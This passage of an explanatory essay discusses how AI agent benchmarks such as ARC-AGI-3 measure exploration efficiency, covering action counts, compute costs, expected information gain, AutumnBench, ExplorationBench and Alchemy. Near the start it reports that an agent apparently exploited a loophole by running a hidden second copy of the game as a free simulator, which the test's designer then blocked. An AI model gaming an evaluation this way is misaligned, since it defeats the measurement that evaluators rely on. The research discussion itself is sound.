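The best argument for leaving this search out of the score is that the agent has to learn its simulator's rules from moves that do count, apart from what the model already knew or guessed. If the agent gets a rule wrong, its search returns a plan that fails in the real game, and those moves count too. By level 3 of ls20, Schema's agent had recorded only 139 moves, and it had to infer from them how a world of 4,096 cells behaves. ARC Prize lists modelling and planning among the abilities the benchmark tests, and says that it asks AI to "efficiently synthesize causal world models", so an agent that plans in a program it has learned is doing what the designers wanted.

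Rodionov reports that an early version of the test software had a loophole that let an agent search without learning. The agent could start a second copy of the actual game and use it as a simulator, where its actions didn't count, and in one case an agent apparently did. Its search would have been correct even if it had understood nothing about the game, so the action count would no longer have measured how efficiently it learned. Rodionov now blocks second copies and internet access, and hides the game's real name.

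However, the action count doesn't show whether an agent found its plan through insight or by trying everything in its simulation. On level 5 of ls20, the complete Schema system needed 65 actions, while the version without search tools needed 233, although both had learned the earlier levels well. The version without search started the level with a program that had passed all 252 checks against past moves, but it had to work out its routes by hand. A person who understands the rules but has trouble finding the route is in the same position, and each wrong turn they take raises the human baseline.

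An agent can also search for the rules themselves without taking any actions. After recording 139 moves, it could generate a million candidate programs and keep one that fits those moves, and its action count would be the same as if it had found the right rules at once. The brute-force program search that won the first ARC competition worked much like this, and *ARC-AGI-3* notes that this approach dominated for the next three years. Schema relies on a language model's judgement to propose rules, so it presumably tests far fewer candidates, but the score would not show the difference.

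The action count therefore measures how much experience an agent needed, as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires. It is a weaker measure of planning, especially on levels where the rules are easy to learn but the route is hard to find. A low count on such a level may mean only that the agent had a correct simulator and enough computing time.

### What the thinking costs

An agent that saves actions can take much more time. Rodionov's agents took a median of 4 hours and 26 minutes per game, compared with 7.4 minutes for the median human attempt, and one of the agents' games lasted 53 hours.

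The human testers' pay works out at $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. The AI runs cost more:

| Player | Games | Score | Total cost | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | about 9 per session | – | $115 plus bonuses | $13 plus bonuses |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter, maximum effort | 55 semi-private | 98.6% | $17,332 | $315 |
| Claude Fable 5 in PRO-LONG | 25 public | 94.6% | $1,500 | $60 |
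| Schema, earlier release | 25 public | 99.0% | $6,447 | $258 |

(The score for Schema counts the better of up to two runs per game, and the cost leaves out the runs that its developers discarded.)

Astra cost about 25 times as much per game as a tester before bonuses. The gap is smaller per finished game. At the testers' 42% completion rate on the public games, each game they finished cost about $35, including the $5 bonus, or roughly a ninth of Astra's cost.

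Neither ratio compares equivalent costs. A tester's pay covers travel and time as well as thought, and the price of an AI run includes hardware and the company's profit. ARC Prize also estimates that powering a tester's brain for a whole session would take 0.6 cents of electricity. By that measure people are far cheaper, but it leaves out the other costs of keeping a person alive and able to play.

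More computing doesn't always go with fewer actions. Astra's maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter was the cheapest of the six, even though the model could think longest before each move. Zeng and colleagues also tested Schema on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where it cost $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for a simple harness. Schema cost more on the early levels and less on most of the later ones, as expected if the agent writes the program once and then reuses it. Hidden information can raise the cost, however. One of the 25 games in PRO-LONG's $1,500 run, bp35, cost $298, a fifth of the total.

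ARC Prize's score doesn't include computing, but its *Leaderboard* plots each result against its cost per task, and its competition limits hardware and time. Frieder's entry, for example, had one graphics processor for nine hours. If a run covers the 55 private games, that is just under ten minutes of processor time per game, not much more than a typical human attempt. An agent that searches for a long time in one game therefore has less time for the others.

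## What other measures separate good exploration from lucky guessing?

Researchers have tried three main alternatives to counting actions. Each removes some of the luck from the result, but needs something that an action count doesn't. Scoring how much each action was likely to reveal requires a list of what might be true. Letting the agent explore freely and then testing what it learned requires a separate set of test questions. Repeating the test many times with different hidden facts requires the money for many runs.

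### How much was an action likely to reveal?

Suppose a prize is in one of eight boxes, all equally likely. A player who opens the right box on the first try finishes sooner than one who tests half the boxes at a time, but only by luck. Expected information gain (EIG) removes that luck by averaging an action's information gain over every result the action could have had.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility. Eight equally likely boxes have an entropy of 3 bits. For an action *d* with possible results *y*,

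EIG(*d*) = H(before) − Σ P(*y* | *d*) · H(after *y*)

A test that shows which half of the eight boxes contains the prize always leaves four boxes, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so its EIG is 1 bit. Opening a single box ends the search one time in eight, which gains 3 bits. The other seven times, it leaves seven boxes, or 2.81 bits, which gains 0.19 bits. The EIG of opening one box is therefore (1/8) × 3 + (7/8) × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits, and the player gets that score whether or not the prize was in the box.

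*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses expected information gain (EIG) to study a cooperative version of Battleship. A Captain has at most 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8-by-8 board, and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board. To score a question, software translates it into a short program and runs it on many sample boards that fit everything the Captain has learned so far. The best question is one whose answer would be "yes" on about half of these boards.

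The partner sometimes makes mistakes, which lowers the value of every question. If a share *p* of the boards gives "yes" and the partner is wrong with probability ε, then

EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)*p*) − H_b(ε)

where H_b is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. Grand and colleagues set ε at 0.1, so even a perfect question is worth only 0.531 bits. A question that is true of one board in eight is worth 0.25.

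For Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak Meta model, 18.5% of the questions had an expected information gain (EIG) of zero because the answer already followed from earlier play. People and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. EIG therefore shows when an agent fails to use its history. An action count also rises when an agent wastes a move, but it rises just as much when a sensible test has an unlucky result.

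However, good questions did not guarantee good play. When the software chose the most informative of up to ten questions that Llama proposed, Llama almost stopped asking redundant ones. Yet its targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting ships without wasting shots, rose by less than 0.03. The score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, above GPT-5's 0.716, only when the software also chose the shots and decided when to ask and when to shoot. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports a similar failure in language-model agents, which consistently found relevant and unexpected information and then ignored it. A score based only on the information found would give these agents full credit.

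### Compared with what?

The amount of information an agent gains depends on the game as well as on the agent. In the ARC-AGI-3 game tu93, a shrinking bar reveals a hidden allowance of moves. If the 85 allowances still possible are equally likely, the second move has an expected information gain (EIG) of about 1.4 bits. That is more than any yes-or-no test can yield, but a random move yields just as much.

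A fairer score compares the chosen action with the alternatives. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in ten simulated scientific problems, such as working out how dugongs grow by asking for an animal's length at chosen ages. It estimates the EIG of the agent's experiment and of 100 random ones. The agent's regret is how far its EIG falls short of the best of these. In tu93, a random move would have no regret as far as the allowance is concerned. With the eight boxes, a guess has a regret of 0.46 bits if the player could have halved the number of possible boxes instead, and none if guessing was the only option.

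GPT-4o had the lowest regret of the six models that Gandhi and colleagues tested. A Qwen model had higher regret but still made good predictions on some problems, so choosing experiments and learning from them seem to be partly separate skills.

EIG can also replace the human baseline. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) gave models objects of various colours and shapes, where one feature, such as being blue, earned a reward. They capped attempts at the most that a player who always picked the most informative object would need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 matched or nearly matched that player. When the reward depended on a combination of colour and shape, most models did much worse. A model can still succeed by luck within this limit, so the researchers averaged the results over 200 episodes.

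All these calculations require a known set of possibilities. Grand and colleagues could generate sample boards because they knew how the ships might be placed, and Gandhi and colleagues wrote a probability model for every problem. Nobody has a list of all the rules an ARC-AGI-3 game might have, so nobody can compute the EIG of most exploratory moves there. But designers could compute it for a single hidden fact, such as which of eight identical doors leads out. If no available action had a higher EIG than trying a door, they would know that the level forces players to guess.

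EIG also looks only one step ahead. If an agent has to walk ten squares to reach a lever that reveals the right door, the walk reveals nothing, so it scores zero. Looking further ahead would solve this, but Grand and colleagues note that planning over everything an agent might come to believe is computationally intractable in general.

### Explore first, take the test later

An examiner who can't list the possible rules can still check whether an agent has learned the actual ones. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built AutumnBench for this purpose. It has 43 small grid worlds. The agent explores each one without a goal or a score, for as long as it likes, and can reset it at any time. It knows what type of test will follow but not the specific question. There are three types:

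- **Prediction:** The agent watches a partly covered recording and picks the missing piece of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection:** One rule changes while the agent is playing, and it has to name the moment when this happened.
- **Planning:** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

An agent that stumbled on one winning sequence while exploring would gain little, because the test requires something else. Luck can still earn some credit, but the examiner can calculate how much. Guessing earns 17% on the prediction questions. On change detection, the published formula gives about 20% of the credit for an extremely late answer but none for one that is too early.

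Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025, and the human score was higher in every environment and on every type of test. But the comparison favours people, because 20 people attempted each problem and the human score is the 80th percentile of their results, while each model had one attempt. On a six-option question, five correct answers out of 20 are enough for a perfect human score, and 20 people guessing at random would reach that number about 23% of the time.

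The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. About an eighth of human actions were resets, and after a reset people tended to repeat much of what they had just done. People run controlled experiments this way, returning to the same starting point, changing one thing and comparing the results. Claude 4 Sonnet did not reset at all in 31 of the 43 environments. In ARC-AGI-3, the reset and every repeated move would count against the player, so the action count penalises a careful method that AutumnBench allows without penalty.

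An action count also gives an agent no reason to learn more than it needs to win. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes gaps in agents' knowledge of their environments to this kind of incentive. Developers usually optimise agents to finish a task in few steps, and these agents often miss details that are irrelevant to the task.

Separating exploration from testing works well for hidden facts that an agent can discover by experimenting. For example, two AutumnBench worlds have hidden processes, such as a timer that runs out of sight, which an agent can study by waiting, resetting and waiting again. Separation also works for facts that the agent can recover from its history, since the test can include direct questions about them. But if the agent can only guess, unlimited exploration lets it try every option, and the test then measures only whether it remembers the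 answer. Separating the phases this way also means that the score no longer depends on how efficiently the agent explored.

In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), including Chollet, propose measuring efficiency by limiting the number of attempts, varying the limit, and plotting how performance rises with experience. They also want games whose rules change during play, so that an agent has to notice when its knowledge is out of date. They leave open how to measure the quality of an agent's world model separately from its success at tasks.

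*Look Before You Leap* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It lets agents explore for up to 100 steps without a task, then subtracts their success rate without exploring from their success rate after exploring. This removes whatever the agents could have achieved anyway through prior knowledge or luck. The difference can be negative, because poor exploration sometimes made agents worse at the task.

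### Does it matter who chooses the experiments?

A newer benchmark, *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), limits exploration and also checks whether the agent's own choices contributed to what it learned. It uses a small invented programming language called AlienCode and gives models a manual that is wrong in many places. For example, the language silently alters every whole number in a program, so a command to print 100 prints 127. A model can run up to 48 test programs over four rounds. After each round, it has to solve 70 new tasks without running anything.

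No model scored above 15.7% before exploring, and the best reached 89.0% afterwards. Models given extra turns to think but no feedback from the language scored 11% or less.

Zhang and colleagues then gave each model the test programs and results from its own best run, without letting it choose what to try next. The median score fell from 67.4% to 41.2%, and with randomly generated test programs it fell to 5.7%. The first drop is surprising because the evidence was identical. It suggests that a model learns more from tests it designs to answer its own questions. However, some of that drop is probably chance, because the comparison is between each model's best of three runs and a single replay. In a second invented world, based on formal logic, replaying a model's own tests worked as well as letting it choose them.

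Test questions have their own weakness, because an agent can learn a rule and still fail to apply it. When a model had correctly stated every rule an AlienCode task required, it solved the task only 73.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by giving the models all the correct rules at the start. Scores in the logic world then rose to between 96% and 100%, so the models' difficulty there had been finding the rules. In AlienCode, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69.5% when it was given the rules and did not explore, but 88.1% when it explored without being given them, so exploring evidently gave it practice as well as knowledge of the rules.

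### The same agent, three very different results

Each model explored AlienCode three times, with the same manual, the same hidden rules and the same limit. These are some of the final scores:

| Model | Best run | Mean | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% |
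| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% |

Scores barely changed when a model answered the same questions again, so the differences between runs arose almost entirely during exploration. Two rules about how the language counts positions in a list affect 51 of the 70 tasks. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in the round in which it found both. A model that happens to test list positions early can therefore do far better than one that starts elsewhere.

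ExplorationBench ranks models by their best run, which rewards this kind of luck. Claude Opus 5 is first by that ranking and Kimi K3 ties for third, but GPT-5.6 Sol is first by the mean and Kimi K3 drops to seventh. Zhang and colleagues publish all three figures and acknowledge that the best run doesn't measure reliability. Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely.

### Redraw the hidden facts

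Another drawback of repeating a test with the same hidden facts is that an agent can reuse an answer it saw in an earlier run or in its training data. Sticky actions guard against memorised sequences by disturbing the agent's moves, but a designer can also change the hidden facts.

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) presents a game built around this idea at DeepMind. The player dips stones into coloured potions, which change their size, colour or shape, and earns points for turning them into valuable forms. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and what each stone is worth. The chemistry stays the same for an episode of ten trials, and then the game draws a new one from 167,424 possibilities. Some principles never change. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects. A good player can therefore learn how to investigate a chemistry, but can't memorise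 the answer.

Because the designers know every possible chemistry, they could also program an "ideal observer", which keeps track of the chemistries that are still possible and plans accordingly. These are mean scores over 1,000 episodes:

| Player | Score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle, which knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, a learning agent | 156.2 |
| Random use of potions, with a simple stopping rule | 145.7 |
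| IMPALA, a learning agent | 140.2 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so VMPO was almost certainly better than random play, but only slightly. A single episode could not have shown this. Standard errors of that size over 1,000 episodes imply that scores vary by about 50 points from one episode to the next, so VMPO would beat the random player in only about 56% of single-episode comparisons.

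The gap between the oracle and the ideal observer measures how much a near-perfect player loses by having to discover the chemistry. The loss is only about four points, or 1.4% of the score. ARC Prize has to estimate the corresponding loss from the best human runs, which depend partly on luck.

VMPO's actions revealed most of the chemistry, but the agent didn't use this information and wasted as many potions in the last trial as in the first. Its exploration would have scored highly on a measure of information gained. When Wang and colleagues gave the agent the chemistry directly, in a version of the game without graphics, it scored nearly as well as the ideal observer.

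Sawyer and colleagues later tested language models on a text version of the game and also changed the chemistry halfway through without telling the models. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7 recovered fully when they wrote summaries after each trial and received general hints about the game. Without these aids, their scores collapsed after the change. Such a test exposes an agent that has merely found a procedure that works, because the agent has to notice that the procedure has stopped working and explore again. Each condition had only ten episodes, however, so small differences between the models mean little.

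### What redrawing can and can't fix

Redrawing helps most when the agent can find a hidden fact with a well-chosen test. In the lamp version of the 64-button game, a program that tries the buttons in order has a 9% chance of beating the reasoner's seven actions on a single fixed level, because the right button may be among the first six. Over many random positions of that button, the reasoner needs far fewer actions on average.

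When the agent can recover a fact from its history, redrawing that fact forces it to remember the current game rather than rely on a previous one. Redrawing would also defeat a program that replays human solutions, if the changes affected the route to the exit.

If players can only guess, redrawing the positions removes the luck but doesn't make the level a better test. In the blind version, an average over 100 random positions would be accurate to within a few points, but the reasoner and the program would have the same average.

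The main obstacle is cost. GPT-6 Astra's cheapest official run cost about $17,000, so ten runs would cost about $170,000 for one model at one setting. Human testing would add no expense, because about ten people already try each game and ARC Prize could give each of them a different version. The median would then cover several positions of the hidden object, as long as the versions were equally difficult.
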